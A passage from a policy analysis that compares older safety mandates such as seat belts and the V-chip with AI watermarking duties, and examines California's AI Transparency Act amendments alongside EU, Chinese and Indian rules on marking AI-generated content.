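The interlock was vulnerable because it inconvenienced the drivers it protected on every trip, and those drivers could vote. A filter that refuses too many harmless questions could provoke a similar reaction. A hidden mark is less likely to, because most users never notice it. The public also has a stronger reason to defend a mark than drivers had to defend the interlock, because a mark protects people other than the user. However, the people who might one day see a fake are not an organised group.

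### Detachable belts and *State Farm*

The next dispute was over defaults. In 1977, after a delay, the department again required passive restraints, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, expected 60% of new cars to have airbags and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

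By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, but most of these belts could easily be detached and left that way. NHTSA reasoned that reconnecting a detached belt takes the same deliberate effort as fastening a manual one, which most people were not making. It said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in use. NHTSA withdrew the rule because it thought the cost of about $1 billion was unreasonable for so uncertain a benefit, and it feared that an expensive rule with little effect would turn the public against safety regulation.

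The insurer State Farm and an insurers' association challenged the withdrawal. The best evidence on what drivers would do came from Volkswagen Rabbits and Chevrolet Chevettes, some of which had automatic belts. Congress had barred the government from relying on interlocks, but carmakers could still fit them, and most of these cars had one.

| Car | Interlock with the automatic belt | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts |
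|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–1980 | Yes | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–1979 | Yes | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | No | 31% | 70% |

In every row of the table, belt use was more than twice as high with automatic belts. NHTSA objected that the interlocks had discouraged people from detaching the belts, and that the buyers were not typical. Use in the 1980 Chevettes was almost as high after General Motors dropped the interlock, which weakens the first objection. The second is harder to answer because, as Justice Rehnquist pointed out in a partial dissent, consumers had bought these cars voluntarily, and people who choose automatic belts may be more willing than others to wear one.

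The Supreme Court left it to NHTSA to decide how far the surveys could be generalised, but held that the agency's explanation was inadequate. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court reasoned that if one permitted technology would fail because people would disconnect it, the obvious response was to stop permitting it. NHTSA also had to explain why it rejected continuous belts, which cannot be detached but let the occupant pull out enough slack to escape. The agency had grouped these belts with interlocks, although they do not interfere with driving.

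Five justices also faulted NHTSA's reasoning about detachable belts. A manual belt must be fastened for every journey, whereas an automatic belt that someone has reattached keeps working until someone detaches it again, so inertia "works in favor of, not against" its use. In NHTSA's own surveys, 20% to 40% of the public opposed wearing manual belts, but a larger group had forgotten them or found them a nuisance, and 20% to 50% of motorists wore belts at least sometimes. Automatic belts could plausibly win over many of those occasional users. The other four justices thought that NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts.

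The Court found that NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, but it did not find that they would work. The Department of Transportation then issued a new Standard 208, which phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. According to a Justice Department brief, the new standard still allowed manufacturers to choose detachable belts.

The seat belt figures give some reason to expect AI safeguards to work with people who don't care much either way, such as a customer who posts an AI picture without thinking about its origin. They are a poor guide to how deceivers will behave, because drivers who detach their belts mainly endanger themselves and gain nothing by fooling anyone.

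### One removal, many copies

The table sets the older devices beside two AI safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who puts it into operation | Whom it mainly protects | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap capability | The state, through the carrier | The public | The person under surveillance, by encrypting |
| V-chip | The parent | The child | The parent, or a child with another television |
| Detachable automatic belt | The manufacturer, by default | The occupant | The occupant |
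| Hidden mark on an AI image | The provider or licensee | People who see the image later | Anyone who handles the file |
| Refusal in an open-weight model | The developer, through training | Possible victims of misuse | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |

In the first three rows, defeating the required feature has only a local effect. A driver who detaches a seat belt affects one car, and a parent who turns off a V-chip affects one television. National seat belt use is therefore roughly the sum of millions of separate decisions, and a survey of drivers can measure it.

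With software, the share of owners willing to tamper with a safeguard does little to predict whether it will last. Suppose a million people have a product with a safeguard, and 1% of them are able and willing to remove it. If the product is a car, at most 10,000 cars lose their protection. If it is an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and post the altered copy, and the other 999,999 can download it without any skill. Whether the safeguard lasts depends more on whether anyone has succeeded in removing it and how easily other people can find the result. Provenance marks are in between, because stripping one file leaves other files marked, but a free program that strips marks spreads as easily as an altered model.

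Easy copying can also help a regulator, because a company that hosts an AI model can change a default for all its users in a day. General Motors could not have reattached every loose belt in its customers' cars that quickly. The V-chip also spread slowly because families do not replace their televisions often. About 17 months after it became compulsory in new sets, only 40% of parents had bought one.

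One way to handle the difference is to limit the duty to what the company controls, as CALEA does. Under such a limit, the provider of a hosted model would remain responsible for most of its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model would not be responsible for almost anything that happens after release, including the safeguard removals that matter most.

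## California's AI Transparency Act: from keeping a capability to complying

California's legislators faced this problem in 2024, when they set out to make AI companies mark generated images, video and audio. SB 942, which created the state's AI Transparency Act, addressed altered models with a duty to keep the capability to comply. In 2025, AB 853 extended the act to platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. In September 2026, SB 1000 replaced the capability duty with a requirement to comply.

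### The 2024 act

SB 942, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), applied to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has over a million monthly visitors or users. Each provider had a capability duty to supply a free tool that lets people check whether its system made or altered a piece of content. It also had an option duty to "offer the user the option" of a manifest disclosure, which is a label that people can see or hear, and a result duty to "include a latent disclosure", which is a hidden mark, in everything its system created in the covered media.

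Feasibility limited only parts of the provider's duty to achieve the required result. The mark had to name the provider and the system, give the time of creation and carry a unique identifier, where "technically feasible and reasonable". It also had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. But the basic requirement that the provider's own tool could detect the mark had no qualifier.

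A provider that licensed its system to another company had to require the licensee by contract to "maintain the system's capability" to include the hidden mark. If the provider knew that a licensee had modified the system so that it was "no longer capable" of marking, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A licensee that kept the marking code intact but never ran it would have met the contract term, and the provider would have had no duty to revoke the licence.

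An earlier draft, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators, was stricter. It required providers to have "reasonable procedures to prevent downstream use" of their systems without marks, and to cut off a licensee when they had "reason to believe" that it had removed a mark.

The committee chose the weaker clause because it saw no way to reconcile a requirement for marking that nobody can remove with open-source licences, which let people alter the software freely. A contract term would discourage removal without making it impossible. The analysis called this approach "a relatively light touch" and recommended it to the sponsors of other AI bills.

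SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. AB 853 delayed it to 2 August 2026, which gave companies more time and matched the start of the European Union's marking rules, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

### Five versions of the licensee clause

The licensee clause changed three times across the drafts of SB 1000, which CalMatters publishes with insertions and deletions marked. The table lists these drafts after the two versions from 2024.

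| Version | What the provider had to arrange | What triggered action | What the provider then had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942, draft of May 2024 | Reasonable procedures, including a contract term against removing marks | Reason to believe that a licensee had removed a mark | Terminate access, with no stated deadline |
| SB 942 as enacted, September 2024 | A contract term to maintain the capability to mark | Knowledge that the modified system could no longer mark | Revoke the licence within 96 hours |
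| SB 1000, February and March 2026 | A contract term that the system includes marks meeting the act's criteria, where feasible | Knowledge that the modified system could no longer mark | Revoke the licence within 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 2026 | Licence terms that the system stays in compliance, where feasible, and that the provider may end the licence | Knowledge that an identifiable licensee's modified system no longer complied | Terminate the licence within 72 hours |
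| SB 1000 as enacted, September 2026 | Notice to the licensee of its own obligations | Knowledge that an identifiable licensee's modified system no longer complied | Terminate or send a notice of noncompliance within 72 hours |

Under the February and March drafts, licensees had to promise to actually mark content, but a provider still had to revoke a license only if the licensee's system had lost the capability to do so. A provider could therefore know that a licensee had switched marking off, in breach of its contract, and have no duty under the act to respond. The June draft fixed this inconsistency by making compliance the test for both the contract and the duty to revoke.

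The June draft also required the provider to end the licence. TechNet, which made its complaint about policing other companies at this stage, asked instead for "direct compliance for third-party licensees", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also wanted an exemption for sales to businesses, arguing that a provider neither knows nor controls what its customers generate. TechNet did not get the exemption, but the August amendments partly met its other request. A licensee that receives a notice must now bring the system into compliance or stop using it, and must report back to the provider within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

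In exchange, the provider no longer has to put anything in the licence. It only has to notify the licensee of "the licensee's obligations under this chapter". The act expressly places only one duty on licensees, which is to respond to a notice of noncompliance, so a licensee that removes marking might not be breaking any rule until it receives a notice.

Some licensees, however, are now covered providers themselves. SB 1000 abolished the threshold of a million users in order to reach people who "download and modify open-source systems", according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). A company that retrains an open-weight image model and offers the result to the Californian public probably has the full marking duty from the first image the model generates. It's less clear that a company "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system if it only builds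 an app around someone else's model and turns off the marking.

The final version also has a gap that SB 942 did not. Under SB 942, a licensee had to stop using the system once the provider revoked its licence. Under SB 1000, the duty to stop applies to a licensee "that receives a notice". If the provider terminates the licence without sending a notice, the act doesn't expressly order the licensee to stop, and the provider seems to have nothing to report to the Attorney General. This hardly matters for a hosted model, because the provider can block the account. But a licensee that has downloaded the weights can keep running them, and it would be up to the provider to sue for breach of the licence.

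SB 1000 is therefore stricter than SB 942 about what counts as a licensee's failure, but more lenient about what the provider must do in response. A licensee that leaves the marking code intact but unused now fails the test, at least if switching the code off means it has "modified" the system. The provider can respond with a letter, whereas SB 942 required it to end the licence. The Assembly's floor analysis describes this change as "accounting for common digital licensing practices", and it solves a practical problem because some open licences cannot be revoked.

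### The main duty, visible labels and assistive speech

The provider's own marking duty now covers content that a system alters as well as content it creates, except for minor modifications such as cropping, resizing or changing the colour. Without that exception, a real photograph that someone had sharpened with an AI tool would carry an AI mark. The mark must also follow widely recognised industry standards. This matters for viewers because platforms will have to read only marks that comply with such standards.

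But the feasibility qualifier now applies to the whole duty, including the basic requirement to put a detectable mark in the file. This probably makes no difference for a large company's image generator, because several companies already mark their images. But a very small provider, or one with an unusual system, can now argue that even the basic mark isn't feasible, an argument it lacked under SB 942.

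SB 1000 removed the duty to offer visible labels, though providers may still offer them. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which had sponsored AB 853, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to tell where content came from. It pointed to Washington State, whose legislature had just passed a similar law that kept visible labels.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that labels encourage people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. This is a real problem, but hidden marks will cause it too once platforms start displaying what they find. ForensicVB, a firm that supported the bill, reported that offenders label genuine child abuse material as AI-generated in the hope that investigators will turn to other cases. Dropping the option would not stop this, because those offenders add the labels themselves. A stronger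 reason to drop it is that it probably achieved little. Experience with the V-chip suggests that few people use optional protections, and anyone who meant to deceive would have declined the label. Still, it was the act's only marking duty that could inform viewers who had no detection tool and no help from a platform.

Disability Rights California had a different objection to marking AI voices, which people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may use in place of their own speech. A mark could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal a disability. The group suggested exempting these tools. Becker feared that bad actors would exploit an exemption, and in June he instead required every mark to state whether the system was designed mainly as assistive technology. This hardly answered the objection, since such a mark would reveal the disability more directly. The final text exempts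 assistive systems until 1 January 2029 and sets a penalty of $50,000 for falsely claiming that a system is assistive. From that date, these systems must mark their output as coming from assistive technology, so the legislature has only postponed the problem.

CITED had more success with the act's exemptions. SB 942 had exempted services that provide only their own video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences", a phrase that CITED considered vague. Only video games remain exempt, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

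### Forty days of unmarked pictures

Suppose a licensee runs a public image app on a provider's model. On day 0 the licensee removes the marking function, and the app then produces 10,000 unmarked pictures a day. The provider finds out on day 40.

For those 40 days the provider has no duty to act against the licensee. But it may be breaching its own marking duty, which covers content from "the covered provider's GenAI system" regardless of what the provider knows. If the altered copy still counts as the provider's system, the provider has been in breach since day 0. TechNet's request for a business exemption reflected this worry. Courts would probably reject that reading, though, because the licensee clause would have little purpose if the provider were already liable for everything its licensees generate.

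On day 40 one of the provider's engineers makes a picture in the app, runs it through the verification tool and finds no mark. This may not yet amount to knowledge, because the app might have lost the mark by compressing the file, as in the flooded-street example, without anyone having modified the model. Suppose the licensee's chief engineer, asked about it that afternoon, admits to removing the function. The time limit then runs as follows.

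- **Hour 0 (day 40):** The provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies.
- **Hour 72 (day 43):** By now the provider must have terminated the licence or sent the notice.
- **Hour 168 (day 47):** If the notice arrived at the last moment, the licensee's 96 hours end here. It must have restored the marking or stopped using the system, and told the provider which.
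- **After hour 168:** If the provider has received no report, or a report that the licensee did neither, it must inform the Attorney General. The act sets no deadline for this.

The next table applies each version of the rule to the same facts. It assumes that everyone obeys but uses all the time allowed.

| Rule | Unmarked pictures end on | Pictures made without marks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | Day 44 | 440,000 |
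| SB 1000, March 2026 draft | Day 42 | 420,000 |
| SB 1000, June 2026 draft | Day 43 | 430,000 |
| SB 1000 as enacted, if the provider terminates | Day 43 | 430,000 |
| SB 1000 as enacted, if the provider sends a notice | Day 47 | 470,000 |

The legislature changed the provider's deadline from 96 hours to 48 and then to 72, but this made little difference because under every version at least 85% of the unmarked pictures appeared before the provider knew of the problem. The procedure starts only when someone tells the provider. If that had happened on day 5, even the slowest version would have ended on day 12, after 120,000 pictures.

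### Does the law reward not looking?

Under the enacted text, the licensee clause does not require a provider to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire" into what licensees do. If a provider checks on its customers and discovers a breach, it has 72 hours to confront or lose a paying customer. It has no such duty if it never checks, so on these incentives alone, a company that cared only about profit would avoid checking.

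American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That could apply in an extreme case, such as when a manager orders staff not to open emails about a licensee. But a provider that merely fails to check can cite the sentence that frees it from any duty to inquire.

One of several good replies to this objection concerns privacy. To monitor every use of a model, a provider would have to inspect what its customers and their users ask for and receive, and some companies run models on their own computers to avoid that. The act itself limits how much personal information a provider may require for access to its system.

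Another reply is that monitoring would be expensive. SB 1000 abolished the user threshold, so a duty to monitor would apply even to very small companies and to individuals, such as a student who publishes an image model. Monitoring would be harder still for openly licensed models, because the developer would have to register everyone who downloads the weights or add software that reports back. Registration would remove much of what makes open release useful, and users could delete the reporting software.

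These replies are convincing for open-weight models and private use, but much weaker for a provider whose known customers run public apps. If a provider had 500 such customers and made one test picture in each app every month, it would make 6,000 pictures a year. At five minutes each, the work would take about 500 hours, roughly a quarter of one employee's working year, and nobody would have to read a customer's data. A legislature could require spot checks like these without requiring surveillance.

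The replies also don't justify the move from "reason to believe" to "knows". Under the 2024 draft's wording, a provider would have had to act on warning signs it already had, such as a user's complaint or a licensee's advertisement for "unmarked" images, without having to read anyone's prompts or register anyone's downloads. Its drawback is uncertainty, because a cautious provider might cut off innocent customers on weak evidence. That was serious when the only remedy was to end the licence. It's less serious now that a provider can send a notice and let the licensee explain or fix the fault, so the final version of SB 1000 would have been a good place to restore the older wording.

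SB 1000 weakens the incentive to stay ignorant of breaches, because a provider that discovers one no longer has to give up the customer. Outsiders can also report breaches. Every provider must offer the public a free verification tool or direct people to another company's, so a journalist or a rival can make a picture in the licensee's app, test it and send the result to the provider. The procedure may come to depend on such reports, much as restaurant inspectors depend on complaints.

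### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

AB 853 deals with people who handle content or models after they are created, or who record real events. The final text, in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), differs considerably from the earliest version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *California AI Transparency Act* (2025).

| Who | Version of March 2025 | As enacted | Starts |
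|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms | Retain any available provenance data, and show either the data or a sign that it exists | Detect provenance data that follows established standards, show it, let users inspect it, and not "knowingly strip" it | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that host code or weights | No duty | Not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the act's disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
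| Camera makers | Let users turn on provenance data, and support it in other companies' apps | Offer the option of a hidden mark, and add one by default | Devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 |

A large platform is a social network, file-sharing service, search engine or mass messaging service with more than two million monthly users. The March version of the bill required these platforms to preserve provenance data, without qualification. TechNet and another industry group opposed it, arguing that provenance technology was too immature for prescriptive rules. The enacted version bars platforms only from knowingly removing the data, and only to the extent feasible. It protects only data that follows a widely adopted standard, which excludes proprietary watermarks that follow none.

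However, AB 853 also requires platforms to look for provenance data, without either condition. This should make it hard for a platform to argue that it unknowingly deleted a signed record that its own software had found. A platform could still plead ignorance if its system was badly designed and compressed each upload before searching for records, because the search would find nothing. Even so, the duties to detect and display provenance data are the closest the act comes to a result duty at the viewer's end.

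The hosting-site duty could be the most demanding of the three, depending on what counts as a "system". The code that adds disclosures to a model's output is usually separate from its weights. If the weights alone count as a system, many image models on sites such as Hugging Face would therefore not comply. If the system includes the software supplied with the weights, a developer can comply by bundling a program that adds disclosures, though anyone who downloads the package can delete that program. The duty also applies only if the site knows that a particular system does not add disclosures, and the act does not require the site to test what people upload.

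Camera makers will have to offer marking and turn it on by default, though buyers can turn it off. AB 853 became stricter here as it passed through the legislature, since the March version only required a setting that users could turn on. The duty still applies only where marking is technically feasible and follows an established standard. A default seems likely to work better for cameras than for AI images, because an honest photographer has good reason to want proof that a picture is real.

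SB 1000 did not amend any of these three sections, but it widened the hosting-site duty. That duty refers to the disclosures that covered providers must place, and until September 2026 only providers with over a million users had to place any. A site could have argued that it could lawfully host models from smaller providers because those models needed no disclosures. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the duty will apply to almost every publicly accessible model that makes images, video or audio.

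### Penalties and enforcement

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers, platforms and camera makers. A provider that broke its marking duty for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted by the day. That is a minor expense for the largest AI companies, but it could ruin a small developer, which the law has covered only since September. A prosecutor might seek a much larger penalty by counting each unmarked image instead, but the daily rule suggests that the legislature intended to count by the day.

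The daily rule does not mention licensees or hosting sites, so a licensee that ignored a notice for a year might owe only a single $5,000 penalty, which would be cheaper than restoring the marks. SB 1000 also deleted a clause that expressly allowed prosecutors to seek a court order against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence.

Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue under the act. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot, so a person deceived by an unmarked fake has no claim under it. SB 1000 ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the amended act permits, so a case about failure to offer visible labels could not have continued after 30 September. The duty to offer them was in force for less than two months.

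Compliance was uneven at first. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes how Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS tested 13 companies that exceeded the original user threshold. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that correctly identified all the test images made with the company's own AI. Some of the seven may now comply without having built a tool, because SB 1000 lets a provider send users to another company's tool.

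By early December 2026 no one appears to have brought a public case under the act. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has acted on AI in other ways. On 30 September his office reported in California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general. In November he sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging in California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. Four months is too short to conclude that prosecutors will ignore the act. But while SB 1000 was pending, his department told legislators that it did not expect a significant effect on its budget, so it was probably not planning for many cases.

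## Marking duties in the European Union, China and India

The European Union's marking rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as California's. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that generate images, video, audio and, unlike California's act, text. Providers must give outputs a machine-readable mark and ensure that people can detect them as AI-generated or altered. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty has applied to many systems for only a few days.

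A provider breaches this duty when an unmarked output leaves its system, even if it has marking software that would have worked. China and India also require marks on outputs. But at some point between the AI system and the viewer, all three regimes impose something weaker than a duty to achieve a result.

### Marks and their quality

Article 50(2) has two parts. The first requires outputs to be marked and detectable, with no feasibility qualifier. The second requires the provider's technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

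The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the four terms. An effective solution can detect the provider's marks, which helps people tell AI content from other content. A reliable one does this accurately in normal conditions, and a robust one still does it after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperable solutions work across different companies' systems. The robustness requirement matters most for making marks persist, because it obliges the provider to plan for what other people will do to the file.

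Under this wording, infeasibility can excuse a weak mark but not the absence of a mark. California's SB 1000, by contrast, also applies its qualifier to the basic duty to mark.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the Commission approved their content, but said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's page for the guidelines now describes them as adopted and offers 22 translations.

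### Who has to mark

Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU or puts it into service there under their own name. The company behind the flooded-street app would probably qualify, even though it didn't train the model. Conventus Law likewise warns that building a product on someone else's model can trigger the marking duty. California's act is less clear about such companies.

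Under the guidelines, the app company may rely on marks that the model's developer or a specialist firm adds, but it must be able to show that those marks comply. If its app strips the marks while shrinking the picture, the company can't shift responsibility to the developer. A company that retrains an existing system and offers the result under its own name also becomes a provider, while the original provider remains responsible for the original system.

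The table shows who owes what in the EU when the picture moves on.

| Party | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Developer that supplies only a model | None, though the Commission encourages it to build in marking |
| Company that offers the app under its own name | Ensure that every picture carries a mark and that people can detect it |
| Business that publishes the picture | Add a visible label if the picture is a deepfake |
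| Private customer who posts it for personal reasons | None |
| Platform that only distributes it | None |

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-made image of a flood on a recognisable street could qualify, but a private customer doesn't have to label it, even when posting it on social media.

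The largest gap is in the rules for platforms. The European Commission says that platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 imposes no duty on a company that only passes content on, even to preserve the marks required by the provider's result duty. The Digital Services Act requires the very largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. Keeping marks could help them do that, but the duty concerns the platform's overall risks rather than any particular file. California will be stricter from January 2027, when its ban on knowingly stripping provenance data takes effect.

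National law fills part of the gap. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) notes that France punishes people who spread AI-generated images or words of an identifiable person without consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or disclosed. This law can apply to a private customer whom the Act doesn't cover, but it wouldn't apply to a picture of an empty flooded street, because no identifiable person appears in it.

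The stranger who sees the picture can complain to a national authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. In California, a year of daily penalties comes to about $1.8 million regardless of the company's size.

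### Outputs that need no mark

The Act itself exempts providers from marking the results of standard editing or of changes that don't substantially alter the material. The European Commission's examples of exempt edits include minor cropping, noise reduction and colourising a black-and-white picture, whereas removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning requires a mark. Surprisingly, the exempt examples also include deleting a background that is visible in the original, although the background can determine what a photograph seems to show. For example, an edit could remove the empty square from a picture of a politician speaking to it. The general test should still require a mark for that edit, because it changes the meaning, but a provider that followed only the examples could leave it unmarked.

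The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words, messages between machines, and intermediate material in film or game production. According to Reed Smith, the final version greatly expanded the exclusions, which now expressly cover AI-generated translations. Few people need protection from unmarked code. Unmarked translations are less clearly harmless because a mistranslated speech can badly mislead people, though a mark would only show that software did the translating, not whether it was accurate.

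A further exemption, for business use, has less support in the Act's wording. Under the guidelines, a provider need not mark strictly technical output, such as an engineering design, if only a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it and safeguards keep it from leaving. The Commission reasons that marking would cost too much for too little benefit, but the Act mentions cost only in the part about the quality of marks, not in the part that requires them. A court would probably tolerate this for a pump diagram that never leaves the factory, though a company that marks nothing on this ground is relying on a non-binding document.

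Live content in games and virtual reality may also go unmarked if nobody records it, marking isn't feasible and users find out in another way that AI made it.

### Marks that people can check

A mark that no available tool can read would breach Article 50(2). Providers must offer anyone who might be exposed to the content a means of detection that gives understandable results. Under the guidelines, detection should preferably use public standards that anyone can build into their own software. Until such standards exist for watermarks, a provider may use its own tool if that tool works with other providers' tools.

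The guidelines are more lenient about when the viewer must learn the result. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens a detection tool. A provider therefore complies even if a viewer scrolls past the content without checking it and never receives the information.

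For viewers, this works much like an option duty. They have the means to check but must choose to use it, and experience with the V-chip suggests that most won't. Journalists and fact-checkers will, and they can pass on what they find, but a popular fake can spread widely before they do.

Checking is also slow at present. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) explains that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each AI company's tool in turn. If there were 20 such tools and each check took a minute, one picture would take 20 minutes. Even if every result were negative, a 21st company could still have made the picture.

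### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting Article 50's general requirements. Six independent experts led the drafting. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

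According to the law firm Slaughter and May, "will" in the Code introduces a mandatory measure, "encouraged" a recommended one and "may" an optional one. Mandatory measures bind only signatories. The table covers the main measures for providers, as DLA Piper and IPTC describe them.

| Measure | Status for signatories |
|---|---|
| Signed metadata stating that AI generated or altered the content | Mandatory where the file format can carry it |
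| An invisible watermark | Mandatory for most content |
| Fingerprinting or logging of outputs | Optional |
| Fuller information about the content's history | Encouraged |
| Keeping metadata marks on content that a user feeds into the system | Mandatory, where feasible and where open standards make the marks recognisable |
| Terms of use that forbid removing marks | Mandatory |
| Not offering or advertising tools for defeating marks | Mandatory |
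| A detection tool or a public specification for one | Mandatory, and normally free |
| A shared way to find the right watermark detector | Mandatory by 2 February 2027 |

The Code requires two layers of marking because no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, as Jones Day (2026) points out. One layer is enough for plain text in a chat window, which can't carry metadata. One layer is also enough for AI built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if its output can't leave the product. Watermarks in short passages of text are unreliable, and a provider may limit the tool for detecting them to verified experts.

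Small providers may charge a reasonable fee when one user makes a burdensome number of checks. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free access.

For watermarks, IPTC describes two ways to meet the February deadline. Providers could use a shared industry standard that sends each query to the right detector, or put a publicly readable signpost in the content itself. With a signpost, a fact-checker would need one tool instead of 20. The signpost might also help someone remove the watermark, because it would reveal which kind to attack.

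Three of the measures concern preservation, but each has limited reach. The duty to keep metadata applies when a signatory's AI system transforms a marked picture, so it doesn't bind a social network that only compresses uploads. A ban in the terms of use gives the provider a claim against a customer who strips marks, but this only helps if the provider finds out and acts. The ban on circumvention tools binds only signatories, and a business that sells mark removers is unlikely to sign.

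Before the guidelines became final, the banking association AFME (2026) pointed out that banks put AI-written material into PDFs and emails, and that each conversion can damage a mark. It asked how providers should make sure that at least one mark stays effective. Two layers of marking improve the chances, but a provider can't test its marks in every customer's software. DLA Piper advises buyers to ask suppliers whether marks survive the conversions in the buyer's own systems. It also warns that three suppliers may each assume that another is handling the marks.

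By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Stability AI or xAI, or the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

Not signing the code isn't a breach, and a company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple among the companies working with Google on AI transparency. But the absence of Midjourney and Stability AI matters, because image generation is their main business. Regulators will have to examine their methods individually.

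### Open-weight models

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to open-source systems, although the Act exempts some of them from other duties. Like Google, a student who puts a free, open-source image generator on a public website in the EU must ensure that its pictures carry marks.

Components are exempt, so someone who publishes only a model, without the software needed to make it a usable system, has no duty under Article 50. The European Commission encourages such developers to build in marking where proportionate and feasible. This limit matters for open-weight image models because the program that writes the marks is usually separate from the weights.

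Suppose a developer releases only the weights of an image model. If a company builds a public app on them, the company becomes the provider and must add marks. The developer probably has no duty to mark, and neither does a private person who runs the model at home and posts the pictures for fun. The Act therefore puts the duty on whoever turns the weights into a product, which is sensible because that company controls the marking software. But the duty doesn't cover hobbyists, and it is hard to enforce against people who ignore the law.

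According to Conventus Law (2026), the March 2026 draft of the Code would have obliged signatories to provide marking in the model itself, while the Commission's draft guidelines only recommended it. The final guidelines keep the recommendation. IPTC's outline of the final Code contains no separate marking measure for models, which suggests that the drafters dropped or softened the earlier one.

Developers that supply only models can still sign the code of practice. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that Article 50(2) does not bind them directly. Their signatures could help companies that build on their models, because those companies would otherwise have to add marking themselves. Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models, has signed.

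### China and India

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and a label in the file's metadata. The visible label is closer to a default duty than a result duty, because a user can ask for the output without it under stated conditions. The metadata label is required either way, but ordinary sharing easily destroys metadata. A viewer could therefore see a picture with neither label even though the provider followed the rules.

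China also bans malicious removal of labels. Article 50 has no such duty to preserve labels, but the word "malicious" limits China's ban by motive. The ban should cover a person who strips a label to pass off a fake. It's harder to apply to a company whose software discards metadata while compressing files. The company may even know that this happens without intending any harm, so "malicious" could be an easier condition to escape than California's "knowingly".

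India amended its IT rules in February 2026 to cover labels, permanent metadata and their removal. A screenshot does not preserve metadata, and the rules require permanent metadata, or another way of recording provenance, only "to the extent technically feasible". California limits its requirement for permanent marks in the same way.

With that qualifier, a provider probably isn't in breach just because a screenshot loses the metadata. A regulator could still require metadata that doesn't expire and that users can't delete through the provider's own service, because this is feasible. That duty would be useful, but it would do little to prevent other people's software from losing the metadata.

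### Does feasibility empty the duty?

A duty that applies only as far as technology allows may require very little. The EU's data protection law is a discouraging precedent. It lets people have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is "technically feasible". According to Data Transfer Initiative's *Data portability* (2026), many organisations have treated those words as a loophole since 2018, and the right never had much effect because the words have no single clear meaning.

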